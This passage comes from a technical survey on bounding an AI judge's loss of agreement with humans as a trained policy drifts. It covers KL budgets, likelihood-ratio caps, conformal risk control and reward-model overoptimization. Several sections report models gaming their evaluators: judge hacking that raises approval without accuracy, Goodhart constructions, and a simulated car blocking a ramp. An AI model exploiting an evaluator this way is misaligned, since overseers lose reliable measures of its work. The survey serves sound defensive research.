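Prinster and colleagues introduce generalized conformal risk control, which searches in the opposite direction. It begins with the strictest setting, loosens it step by step, and stops before the first setting whose average loss exceeds α, so every setting stricter than the chosen one has also passed. This search alone does not guarantee an expected loss of at most α, and they construct three loss functions for which the expected loss is 1.5α. Their guarantee also requires that the loss change smoothly with the setting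 and that replacing one calibration point not move the chosen setting much. The expected loss is then at most α plus the loss's steepest rate of change times the average movement of the chosen setting.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, independently derived guarantees that depend on stability and applied them to classifiers that abstain. He assigns a loss of 1 to an accepted error, 0 to an accepted correct answer and α to an abstention, so the average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. The guarantee lets the average loss exceed α by an amount that shrinks as the calibration set grows, and increases with the number of ranks the threshold moves when one case is left out. But his final corollary applies this excess to the selective risk without dividing it by the acceptance rate. The coin-flipping judge is a counterexample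 to this corollary, as it was to SCOPE's theorem, because its threshold moves so little that the excess is tiny, yet half of its accepted verdicts are wrong.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

A judge's disagreement on a given response has no setting to tighten. Conformal policy control, the main method of Prinster and colleagues, adjusts the policy instead. It blends the trained policy π1 with the safe policy π0 by capping how much more likely any response may become:

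π_β(y|x) = min( π1(y|x), β · π0(y|x) ) / ψ

Here β is the cap, and ψ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is small enough, every response is capped and π_β equals π0. As β grows, π_β approaches π1. The calibration works as follows:

1. For a given β, weight each labelled response by its ratio π_β/π0, as in weighted conformal prediction.
2. Add one imaginary response with the maximum loss B and the largest weight that any response could have under π_β. It stands for the next response, which nobody has seen yet.
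3. Compute the weighted average loss, including the imaginary response.
4. Repeat for larger values of β until this average first exceeds α, and keep the last β that passed.

After renormalizing, the largest ratio of the final policy to π0 is W = β/ψ, not β. At β = 1, ψ equals 1 − τ, where τ is the total-variation distance between π0 and π1. If training moved the policy by τ = 0.99, even a cap of β = 1 lets some responses become 100 times as likely as under π0. The developer should therefore look at W.

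In the padded-answer example, the judge and humans disagree on exactly the padded answers. If the developer tolerates 20% disagreement and 50 of the 500 labelled answers are padded, the search stops at β = 1.72, where the capped policy writes padded answers 19.7% of the time. Without the imaginary response, the cap would be 1.75 and the policy would write padded answers exactly 20% of the time.

The cap on the padded share depends on the calibration set. It is 23.8% when 40 of the 500 answers are padded and 16.7% when 60 are, and it averages 19.9% over calibration sets. The guarantee also holds on average over calibration sets, so a particular developer may end up above the tolerance.

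### Producing responses from the capped policy

The developer can use rejection sampling to draw from π_β without training a new model. They either draw a response from π1 and keep it with probability min(1, β·π0/π1), or draw one from π0 and keep it with probability min(1, π1/(β·π0)), and they draw again after a rejection. Both models have to score each draw. In the example, the developer keeps 87% of responses drawn from π1 and 51% of those drawn from π0.

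Drawing from π0 takes W attempts per response on average, however far π1 has moved. Drawing from π1 takes fewer attempts when the cap is loose, but can take far more when it is tight. For cases in between, Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing from a mixture of the two policies.

### The guarantee and its stability term

Their theorem covers a loss between 0 and B and assumes that π0 already has an expected loss of at most α. The expected loss of the capped policy is then

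expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · η

The stability term η is the expected relative change in the chosen cap β when one calibration point is replaced. If replacing one point typically moves β from 2.00 to 2.02, η is 0.01. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, the guarantee is then 10.9% instead of 10%.

This condition is easier to satisfy than the one for general losses because it assumes nothing about the loss's smoothness. For every pair of policies, changing β by 1% changes the capped probability of any response by at most about 1%. In the padded-answer example, replacing one padded answer in the calibration set with a plain one moves the cap by 2.2%, so the theorem guarantees at most 21.8% disagreement. The actual average is 19.9%. η depends on the data, so a developer has to estimate it, for example by recomputing the cap with points left out.

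The theorem assumes exact weights, and Prinster and colleagues approximate them in three ways:

- If the calibration data come from several earlier policies, the exact weights require a sum over every ordering of the data. They treat the data as independent draws from a mixture of those policies. A developer whose labels all come from π0 doesn't need this approximation.
- They estimate the largest possible weight by the maximum over a sample of responses, which can miss a rare response with a higher ratio. When all labels come from π0, the developer can use W instead.
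- They estimate ψ from a single pool of samples. For a chat model ψ differs between prompts, so the developer would have to draw extra responses to each calibration prompt. This takes computation but no human labels.

### What the experiments tested

The experiment closest to language-model evaluation tested generalized conformal risk control as a filter on medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, not as a cap on a policy. GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, not a person, marked each claim as true or false by comparing it with a reference answer. The filter removed claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss was the share of false claims among those left. Over 25 random splits, this share stayed at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two older methods. One of those methods had to be more cautious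 because it aims for a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability instead of on average.

Three other experiments did cap a policy. They used active learning, in which a model chooses which records to learn from next, and the policy preferred records the model was least certain about. Prinster and colleagues artificially marked some records in three regression datasets as infeasible, mostly the unusual ones that such a policy favours. Capping the policy kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% target while prediction error fell. On some datasets the error was lower than without a cap. Calibration began with only about ten records. The policy chose from a finite list, so its probabilities were easy to compute.

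The second test used a language model with 14 million parameters to improve sequences of 32 symbols. The objective was a synthetic function that imitates protein design, in which some sequences are infeasible. Prinster and colleagues trained the model for 20 rounds on pairs of better and worse sequences. Without a cap, more than 80% of its outputs became infeasible. With a cap, the infeasible share followed the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60%, which would be far too loose for a judge, gave slightly better sequences than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

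In the last test, on a synthetic two-dimensional optimization problem, the capped method stayed well below its 40% tolerance. A standard method exceeded that tolerance at all three sampling temperatures tested.

None of these experiments used an AI judge's agreement with humans as the loss. The capped language model was also tiny and wrote very short outputs, so its likelihood ratios were much less prone to the scoring errors that build up over hundreds of tokens.

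### Using the judge's disagreement as the loss

The method applies directly to a judge. The loss is 1 if the human label lies outside the judge's set and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. The developer needs the log-probabilities of both policies, a judge with a fixed threshold, and human labels on responses from π0 but not from π1.

The developer needs one set of labels to set the judge's threshold and another to set the cap. With 500 labels and a 90% target, the threshold is the 451st smallest score, so exactly 49 labelled responses have higher scores if none tie. If the same labels were used for the cap, the search would count 49 disagreements whatever the judge's true disagreement rate.

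The assumption that π0 already meets the tolerance matters more here than in the experiments. With a 10% tolerance and no policy change, the imaginary response counts as one disagreement out of 501, so the method allows at most 49 real ones. If the judge's true disagreement rate is 10%, about half of all label sets contain more than 49, and in those cases the developer has to stay with π0. To leave room for the policy to change, the judge's disagreement rate has to start below the tolerance. The table shows how much room there is with a 10% tolerance and 500 labels that contain the expected number of disagreements.

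| Disagreement under π0 | Worst-case KL budget (nats) | Largest W if training favours exactly the judge's mistakes | Largest W if training is unrelated to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.144 | 8.5 | 50 |
| 2% | 0.084 | 4.6 | 44 |
| 5% | 0.021 | 1.9 | 28 |
| 8% | 0.003 | 1.2 | 11 |

If training favours exactly the judge's mistakes, the developer gains almost nothing from the labels, because at a starting rate of 5% the maximum-ratio bound would have allowed W = 2 without any calibration of the cap. But if the changes are unrelated to the mistakes, the weighted disagreement rate stays near 5% at every β, and only the weight of the imaginary response limits the search. The developer can then let some responses become 28 times as likely.

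These caps are meaningful only if the ratios are accurate. An error of 1.2 nats per response, the size that Landesberg and Narayan's clone test suggested, multiplies a ratio by 3.3, which is more than the cap of 1.9.

A developer who wants a guarantee for their own calibration set, not only on average, can combine the cap with the betting test described earlier. That test needs a known maximum ratio, which is W for a capped policy. The developer fixes a list of caps in advance, tests them in order from π0 outwards, and stops at the first failure. As in Trust or Escalate, the fixed order removes the need to correct for multiple tests. The chosen policy meets the tolerance with probability at least 1−δ, with no stability term, but this method gives a tighter cap from the same labels.

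### A cap on the ratio and a cap on the average

A KL budget limits the average log-ratio, while a ratio cap limits the ratio of every response. The cap implies a budget, because an average cannot exceed its maximum:

KL(π_β ‖ π0) ≤ ln W

A cap of W = 4 therefore keeps the divergence below 1.39 nats, but a small divergence does not imply such a cap. As shown earlier, training can raise one response from one in a million to 1% with a divergence of just 0.08 nats. If the judge is wrong about that response, disagreement rises by a percentage point. With W = 4, the response could appear at most four times in a million.

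The cap also limits how much reweighting reduces the effective sample size, which is about n divided by the mean ratio under the new policy. That mean cannot exceed W, so 500 labels have an effective sample size of at least about 125 when W = 4. A KL budget gives no such lower bound, because a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the weights.

The KL penalty has practical advantages over the cap. It is already part of training, and the resulting model needs no further processing, whereas the cap requires running both models each time the system answers. The cap can also discard much of what training achieved. If π1 is 10 nats from π0 and the search stops at W = 28, the deployed policy is at most 3.3 nats from π0, and the developer is in effect using π1 to choose among a few dozen drafts that π0 could have written.

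## How large the KL divergence is in trained models, and what happened to the judges

For a judge that starts at 10% disagreement, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how high disagreement can rise once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats per response, and the coin-flip bound no longer does at 2.3. Most of the reported divergences below exceed both figures. Measurements of how the judges' performance changed are rarer, and they range from a slight improvement to a large loss.

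### Reported divergences

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe training a 52-billion-parameter assistant at Anthropic by RLHF. They penalized KL divergence from the initial policy with a coefficient of 0.001 and limited most responses to 128 tokens. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 moves a 50% preference to 52.5%, and they suspected that they could have left the penalty out.

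The 100 nats are an upper limit on typical values, so a given policy's final divergence is still unknown. As a rough comparison, Bai and colleagues judged that their best assistants did about as well as best-of-64 sampling from the initial policy, or better. They put the divergence of best-of-64 at ln 64, or 4.2 nats, while Mroueh's sharper formula gives 3.2. Reinforcement learning probably moved the policy further than that, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization.

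Theory also sets a floor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an argument that applies whenever rewards are normally distributed under the starting policy, with standard deviation σ. At a divergence of K nats, the mean reward can rise by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain in mean reward ≤ σ√(2K)

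Raising the mean reward by one standard deviation therefore takes at least 0.5 nats of KL divergence. Raising it by two takes at least 2 nats, at which point Pinsker's inequality no longer gives a useful bound. Best-of-64 gains about 2.3 standard deviations, and any method needs at least about 2.7 nats to match it. A developer who keeps the divergence within 0.0122 nats, so that agreement falls by at most five points, can raise the mean reward by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

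The table lists reported divergences in order of size, along with the 2019 RLHF targets from an earlier section. The last column shows how low the judge's initial rate of disagreement with people must be for the coin-flip bound to rule anything out.

| Policy | Divergence (nats per response) | Starting disagreement must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 1 in 6 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 1 in 24 |
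| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in 370 |
| RLHF on 24-token continuations (2019) | targets of 6 and 10 | 1 in 400 and 1 in 22,000 |
| Best-of-8,192 | 8.0 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| RLHF on responses of up to 128 tokens (2022) | typically below 100 | 1 in 10⁴³ at the ceiling |

Bai and colleagues collected human comparisons on best-of-16 responses, Gao and colleagues ran best-of-1,000 and best-of-60,000, and Aouad and colleagues went up to best-of-8,192. The best-of-n figures come from the formula and do not depend on response length. For these policies, the limit 1 − (1−p)ⁿ always rules out some disagreement rates, but few at these sizes. At n = 1,000, for example, a disagreement rate of 1% could rise to 99.996%.

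*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which tests a variant of RLHF on summaries and dialogue, varied the penalty coefficient to produce a range of final KL divergences. The reward did not rise steadily with the divergence, which the paper attributes to noise in training. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in every reinforcement-learning experiment except those that tested the penalty itself. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective limits the total divergence. A policy would have to average less than 0.0004 nats per token to stay below 2 nats over a 5,000-token response.

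Published definitions also use different units. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on heavy-tailed reward errors, averages the divergence over the states the policy visits, which gives a per-token figure for a language model.

### A reward model in place of the humans

Measuring how a stand-in for human judgment fails when a model is trained against it takes many human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

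This design meets the assumptions of the bounds unusually well, because the prompts come from one distribution, the gold model stays fixed, and only the policy changes. But its result is an average score rather than a rate of agreement.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

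The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and its training data, and larger proxies had a smaller β. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gold score is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at e times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. So if the gold score peaked at 5 nats, the whole gain would be gone by 20 nats with best-of-n and by 37 with reinforcement learning.

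The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 6 nats, then tested its predictions up to 10. They warn that the reinforcement-learning curve probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. The bounds on agreement are useful only in that region.

One of their examples shows the failure on a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy scored a passage about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, and the gold model scored it −0.34. Single prompts do not follow the average curve closely, and on this one the gold score recovered at n = 30,000.

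### What the KL penalty changed

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as early stopping would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

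If this holds generally, a developer can enforce a KL budget by stopping training when the measured divergence reaches the limit. A KL penalty would not produce a better policy at that divergence, and the bounds on agreement would be the same for both methods, because they depend only on the divergence.

The same paper shows why KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Best-of-n reached its peak at a much smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did, though the two looked similar when plotted against the proxy score. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither score, as with the added greeting, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

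*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a reward model. Its fitting error was half that of a quadratic in KL. GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold model, so the curve is only as reliable as GPT-4's agreement with people at each divergence, and that agreement is what is in doubt.

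Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design to find how the best KL divergence depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the budget should grow with that logarithm. For 300,000 comparisons the logarithm is 12.6, and a correction for comparisons that do not carry over to other prompts lowers it. For one proxy, the square-root law fitted the peak gold scores with an R² of 0.992, but a plain logarithm reached 0.990, so the data hardly distinguish the two. They tested best-of-n and an idealized form of KL-penalized training, not reinforcement learning itself.

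Their advice is about reward, and it suggests KL budgets of several nats. At that size, no bound based only on distance can certify a judge that initially disagrees with humans 10% of the time.

### A bound on the evaluator's error

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies the same reasoning to any evaluator whose score is used for optimization. Let the error be the evaluator's score minus the true reward, and suppose that it always lies in an interval of width M. Then the average error changes by at most

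M√(KL/2)

This is the earlier limit on a bounded loss, with Pinsker's inequality applied to τ. Wahi calls the result elementary and notes that it can be loose. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so M is 2 and the limit reaches 1 at only 0.5 nats. At that point, an evaluator whose average error was zero could have an average error as large as the whole scoring scale.

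For an AI judge, this average can hide disagreement because errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that wrongly approves 10% of responses and wrongly rejects another 10% has an average error of zero but disagrees with people on 20% of responses. Counting each disagreement as 1 and each agreement as 0 avoids this cancellation. M is then 1, and the bound is the same as for lost coverage.

Wahi also compares three ways to optimize against an evaluator: training the weights, selecting among samples, and editing a prompt that the system reuses. Their KL divergences are limited in different ways:

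- Training can move the policy as far as the reward, the penalty and the stopping rule allow.
- Best-of-n has the known limit given earlier, which grows only with ln n.
- A cap on the length of a prompt, or on the number of edits, gives no useful limit, because one added line can change most responses.

Changing a prompt can also shift a model's responses, so these bounds matter even to a developer who never retrains the model. Wahi cites a production system in which one prompt edit raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change. If only the prompt changed, the coin-flip bound implies a KL divergence of at least 0.72 nats per response. At that divergence, a second judge whose disagreement with humans started at 10% could reach 59%.

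Distance alone does not determine which methods are riskier. In one of Wahi's examples, a policy 0.013 nats from the start moves towards the output that the evaluator overrates and has a larger error than a policy 0.28 nats from the start, which moves away from that output.

Another example, with five possible outputs, shows that the bound can also be nearly exact. The evaluator gives the most common output a score of 0.9, although its true reward is 0. A limited prompt edit raises that output's probability from 50% to 92%, and the true average reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04. By the example's numbers, the policy moves 0.44 nats and the average error grows by 0.39, close to the 0.44 that the bound allows. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because Wahi ran no new experiments on language models.

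### Agreement before and after training

Few papers report how often a judge agreed with people both before and after a model was trained against it. The closest measurement with real raters comes from Bai and colleagues. Their preference model predicts which of two responses a person will choose. It was right on 74% of test pairs from the initial policy's data, 70% from data collected mostly with best-of-16 sampling, and 67% from RLHF policies.

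Disagreement rose from 26% to 30% under best-of-16. If both responses in a pair come from best-of-16, the divergence is 3.7 nats. The coin-flip bound for a 26% starting rate reaches 100% at 1.35 nats, so it would have allowed disagreement to rise all the way to 100%. The total-variation distance between the old and new distributions of pairs is between 0.78 and 0.95. By the identity for lost coverage, a 4-point loss of agreement means the model did only about 4 to 5 points worse on the pairs that became more common than on the pairs they replaced.

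This test looks milder than the developer's case for two reasons. The researchers had trained the preference model on data from all three groups, so it had already seen the later policies' writing. They also attribute the decline to better responses being harder to tell apart, which would make judging harder for people as well as models. The researchers' own agreement with the crowdworkers was only about 63%. The conversations also changed between groups, along with the policy.

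The preference model's scores were further off than its choices. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the assistant from different points in training and saw much less improvement than the scores predicted. A significant part of the gap arose because the model had scored responses to held-out prompts, while the crowdworkers held live conversations. A KL divergence measured on the training prompts would not capture any of that part.

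Bai and colleagues also tried a check that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed early in training and later diverged, with the unused model scoring the policy lower. A developer could run the same check with two judges, but it would not detect mistakes that both judges make.

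Training against a weak judge can do much more damage. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models to produce answers that AI judges would approve, then tested them on 200 held-out problems. With one judge, the share of answers it marked correct rose from 57% to 91%. Accuracy rose by at most 3.7 points, about one standard error, for any pairing of model and judge, measured with the model always choosing its most likely next token. The judge's approval rate therefore rose at least 30 points more than accuracy. Some of that gap could come from the judge rejecting fewer correct answers, which would be an improvement. With weaker judges, accuracy fell, to 9% and 2% for the smallest model.

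KL divergence isn't useful for answers chosen in this way, because each prompt has only one possible answer and the divergence is infinite if even one answer changes. The total-variation distance is the share of prompts whose answer changed, and it must have been at least 0.34 for approval to rise that much.

The measured gain also depends on the sampling method. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, training raised the accuracy of answers sampled at random from each model's distribution by 13 points for one model and 23 for another, but hardly changed the accuracy of their most likely answers. Training had concentrated the samples on answers that the models already favoured. A comparison before and after training has to use the same sampling settings, or this effect will look like a change in the judge or the model.

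*RLSR* (2025) trained a model on an AI judge's verdicts about integration problems whose answers a program could check. The judge's error rates were around 10%. Over training, the judge approved a gradually larger share of wrong answers but rejected about the same share of correct ones. This breaks Lee and colleagues' assumption, discussed earlier, that error rates stay constant. The program marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting, so part of the measured rise may not be real.

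*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained models to recall facts and compared six AI judges with human annotators on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. Agreement with the humans rose for most of the judges, and it reached 95% for Qwen2.5-72B, the judge used in training. No judge approved an answer that the humans rejected, either before or after training. The researchers suggest that training made the answers more definite and so easier to assess.

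With 100 answers, a rate of 95% has a confidence interval of about 89% to 98%, so changes of a few points could be chance. At one stage, the humans rejected 44 answers and the judge approved none of them. That result is consistent with a true false-approval rate of up to 6.6%, and training could multiply an error that common.

Other studies don't measure how the judge's agreement with humans changes during training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) checked its judge against three annotators on 150 responses from 11 models. The judge's rankings matched the annotators' about as well as the annotators' rankings matched one another, but the paper pools the responses, so its figures cannot show whether agreement changed during training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) says that it has no independent measurements of human agreement yet. It relies on held-out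 prompts scored by the same judge, which can reveal overfitting to the training prompts but not responses that fool the judge.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports the same pattern beyond AI judges. In four realistic settings, including RLHF, a proxy reward correlated with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, but the correlation broke down after training optimized the proxy.

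### An experiment that would measure the loss

The missing measurement is the disagreement rate of a fixed judge at several known distances from π0. A developer or a research group could obtain it as follows:

1. Calibrate a judge on labelled responses from π0, then freeze the judge, its prompt and its threshold.
2. Train three copies of π0: one against the judge itself, one against a separately built reward model, and one against the judge with a KL penalty.
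3. In each run, save checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 nats per response, measured on the prompts that the judge will see.
4. Draw new responses from π0 and all 18 checkpoints, using the same prompts and the same sampling settings.
5. Mix the responses and give them to the same raters over the same period, without revealing which checkpoint wrote each one.
6. Estimate the total-variation distance of each checkpoint from the log-probabilities, and run the clone test first.

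Detecting a rise in disagreement from 10% to 15% with 80% probability takes about 680 labels per checkpoint, or about 13,000 for the 19 sets of responses. A checkpoint at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats would add little, since disagreement there can be at most 14.5%.

Comparing the first two runs would help explain any loss of agreement. If disagreement rises only in the run against the judge, the model has learned to exploit mistakes specific to that judge, and a developer could avoid most of the loss by training against something else. If it rises equally in both, either the judge and the reward model make the same mistakes or the new responses are harder to judge. Comparing the first and third runs at equal divergence would test with real people whether a KL penalty has any effect that early stopping does not.

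Dividing each rise in disagreement by the measured total-variation distance would show how close real training comes to the worst case, where the ratio is 1. For the best-of-16 data from Bai and colleagues, the ratio is about 0.05.

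## Unbounded rewards and the choice of divergence

A judge that starts at 10% disagreement with people stays at or below 15% if training moves the policy by no more than 0.0122 nats per response. Yet *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies with a KL divergence close to zero have an arbitrarily high average reward but are no more useful than the original model. These results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The probability of disagreement cannot exceed 1, whereas very few responses can greatly change the average of a reward with no upper limit.

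### Heavy and light tails

A reward has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s. One example is a power law in which the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, and so does any reward with an upper limit. A reward above 20 has a probability of 1 in 8,000 under the power law and about 2 in a billion under an exponential distribution with mean 1. The power law's mean is only 1.5, so the difference may not show up in typical responses.

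### A high average from very few responses

The proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* constructs a policy π1 from π0 in three steps:

1. Pick a high reward t, and let p be the probability that a response from π0 scores above it.
2. Multiply the probability of every response above t by the same factor, so that their total probability becomes δ = c/t for some constant c.
3. Scale down the probabilities of all other responses so that the total is one.

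The responses above t add at least about δ·t = c to the average reward. Only two likelihood ratios occur, so the KL divergence is the coin-flip divergence defined earlier:

kl(δ‖p) ≈ δ ln(δ/p)

For the power law and c = 10, this gives:

| Threshold t | Probability above t, π0 | Probability above t, π1 | Rise in average reward | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
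| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 10⁷ |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 | 10⁹ |

From the first row to the last, the extreme responses become a trillion times rarer under π0, but ln(δ/p) only doubles. Because δ falls by a factor of 10,000, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in average reward stays the same. The gain can also grow. For example, if the reward exceeds t with probability t^(−0.8) under π1, then at t = 10¹⁰ the average reward rises by 150 with a KL divergence of 0.0000005 nats.

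When the reward is heavy-tailed, the penalized objective has no maximum for any penalty coefficient λ. The optimal policy would tilt π0 by exp(r/λ), but the average of exp(r/λ) under π0 is infinite.

For an exponential reward with mean 1, p is e^(−t), so δ ln(δ/p) approaches c as t grows and the cost never vanishes. More generally, if the average of exp(s·r) under π0 is finite for some positive s, then

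average reward under π1 ≤ (ε + ln E[exp(s·r)]) / s, with the expectation under π0

Choosing the best s gives a finite upper bound on the new average, and this bound approaches the old average as ε goes to zero. For the exponential reward, a KL divergence of 0.005 nats can raise the average by at most 0.10, and one of 10 nats by at most 12.6.

### Why agreement is safe

The policies in the table are at TV distances of about 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% from π0. The judge's coverage can therefore fall by at most those amounts, although the average reward rises by 15 in each case. This bound holds even if people and the judge disagree about every extreme response.

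The light-tailed limit also explains why the policies in the construction are no more useful than the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the measured reward as true utility plus an error. If utility has a light upper tail, a small KL divergence can raise its average only slightly, so nearly all the gain in measured reward must come from the error. If utility also has a light lower tail, its average can't fall much either, so the trained model is about as useful as the starting one despite its higher measured reward.

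### When a few disagreements do most of the harm

An agreement guarantee bounds how often the judge disagrees with humans, but not how much harm each disagreement causes. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 10% of π0's responses, and nearly all of these mistakes are minor, with a harm of 1 each. One response in 10 million contains a dangerous medical error that the judge also approves, with a harm of 1,000,000. The average harm is then 0.2 per response, and half of it comes from the rare errors.

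A KL budget of 0.005 nats allows training to raise the probability of the dangerous errors from 0.00001% to about 0.064%. Disagreement then rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the average harm rises from 0.2 to about 640.

Conformal risk control can bound an average loss directly, but it adds an imaginary response with the maximum loss to the sample. With 500 labels, that response raises the average by almost 2,000 here. The labeled responses are also unlikely to include any of the dangerous errors.

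A cap on the likelihood ratio works better. If no response is more than W times as likely under π1 as under π0, the average of any nonnegative harm rises by at most a factor of W, even if the harm is unbounded. With W = 4, the average harm stays at or below 0.8. The developer still needs an estimate of the harm under π0, and 500 labels can't provide one for errors this rare. Testing the model specifically for dangerous errors would be a better use of labels.

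### How heavy the tails of reward models are

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also examined the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

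Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that writes the best sequence they found 1% of the time and otherwise matches Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would be only about 0.026 higher. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so there may be high-scoring outputs that require less KL divergence.

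Light-tailed error does not guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimize. The paper proves that if the error is both light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without limit. Real errors probably depend on utility, and the paper suggests that this is why small reward models show overoptimization. It gives an example in which utility is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of utility, but the error varies only when utility is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher scores then does not raise average utility without limit. The paper gives the limiting average as 0, but it is 1, because among the responses with variable error, those with utility near 1 need the least error to reach a high score.

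A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed construction. An AI judge's verdicts and 1-to-5 ratings are bounded, but the log-odds of its verdicts are not, so a developer who trains on log-odds should clip them. Clipping can cause errors where extreme outcomes matter. The paper's example is a stock-trading agent that would have no incentive to avoid a huge loss if it received the same reward as for a moderate one.

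### Penalizing χ² instead of KL

Another remedy is to limit χ², which would exclude the policies in the table above because their χ² grows from 10⁵ to 10⁹ as the KL divergence goes to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related argument. They define a proxy reward as one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as the proxy for short commutes. The trained policy stopped a car on a motorway on-ramp, so that motorway traffic moved faster while the cars behind the stopped one waited indefinitely.

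With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, their main theorem is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1−r²)·χ²) )

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the proxy minus r times the true reward. This difference has variance 1−r² under the base policy, so its average changes by at most √((1−r²)·χ²) when the policy changes. Rearranging gives the theorem.

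Best-of-n sampling shows how much optimization the theorem allows. Take a single prompt, normally distributed proxy rewards and r = 0.8:

| n | Gain in proxy reward | √χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | +0.44 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | +0.19 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 3.91 | −0.34 |

The proxy reward keeps rising, but by n = 32 the theorem can't rule out reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a policy can improve both rewards in cases where the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy.

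A χ² bound requires the reward to have finite variance. If a reward exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), its average is finite but its variance is infinite, and the construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart* can raise the average while χ² goes to zero.

### Choices and visits

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose penalizing divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, instead of between their choices in each state. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance per step of entering a bad state that it can never leave, and training raises this to 2%. The KL divergence is only 0.004 nats per step, but the chance of avoiding the bad state for 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence per step can rule out reward hacking in general, whichever f-divergence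 it uses.

The proof relies on averaging over steps. Summing the KL divergences of the choices instead always gives at least the KL divergence between the visit distributions. In the example, the sum is about 0.17 nats over the 100 steps, so by Pinsker's inequality, any probability can change by at most 29 percentage points. The actual change is 23 points. The ε values in earlier sections are sums over a whole response, so they already account for small changes that accumulate.

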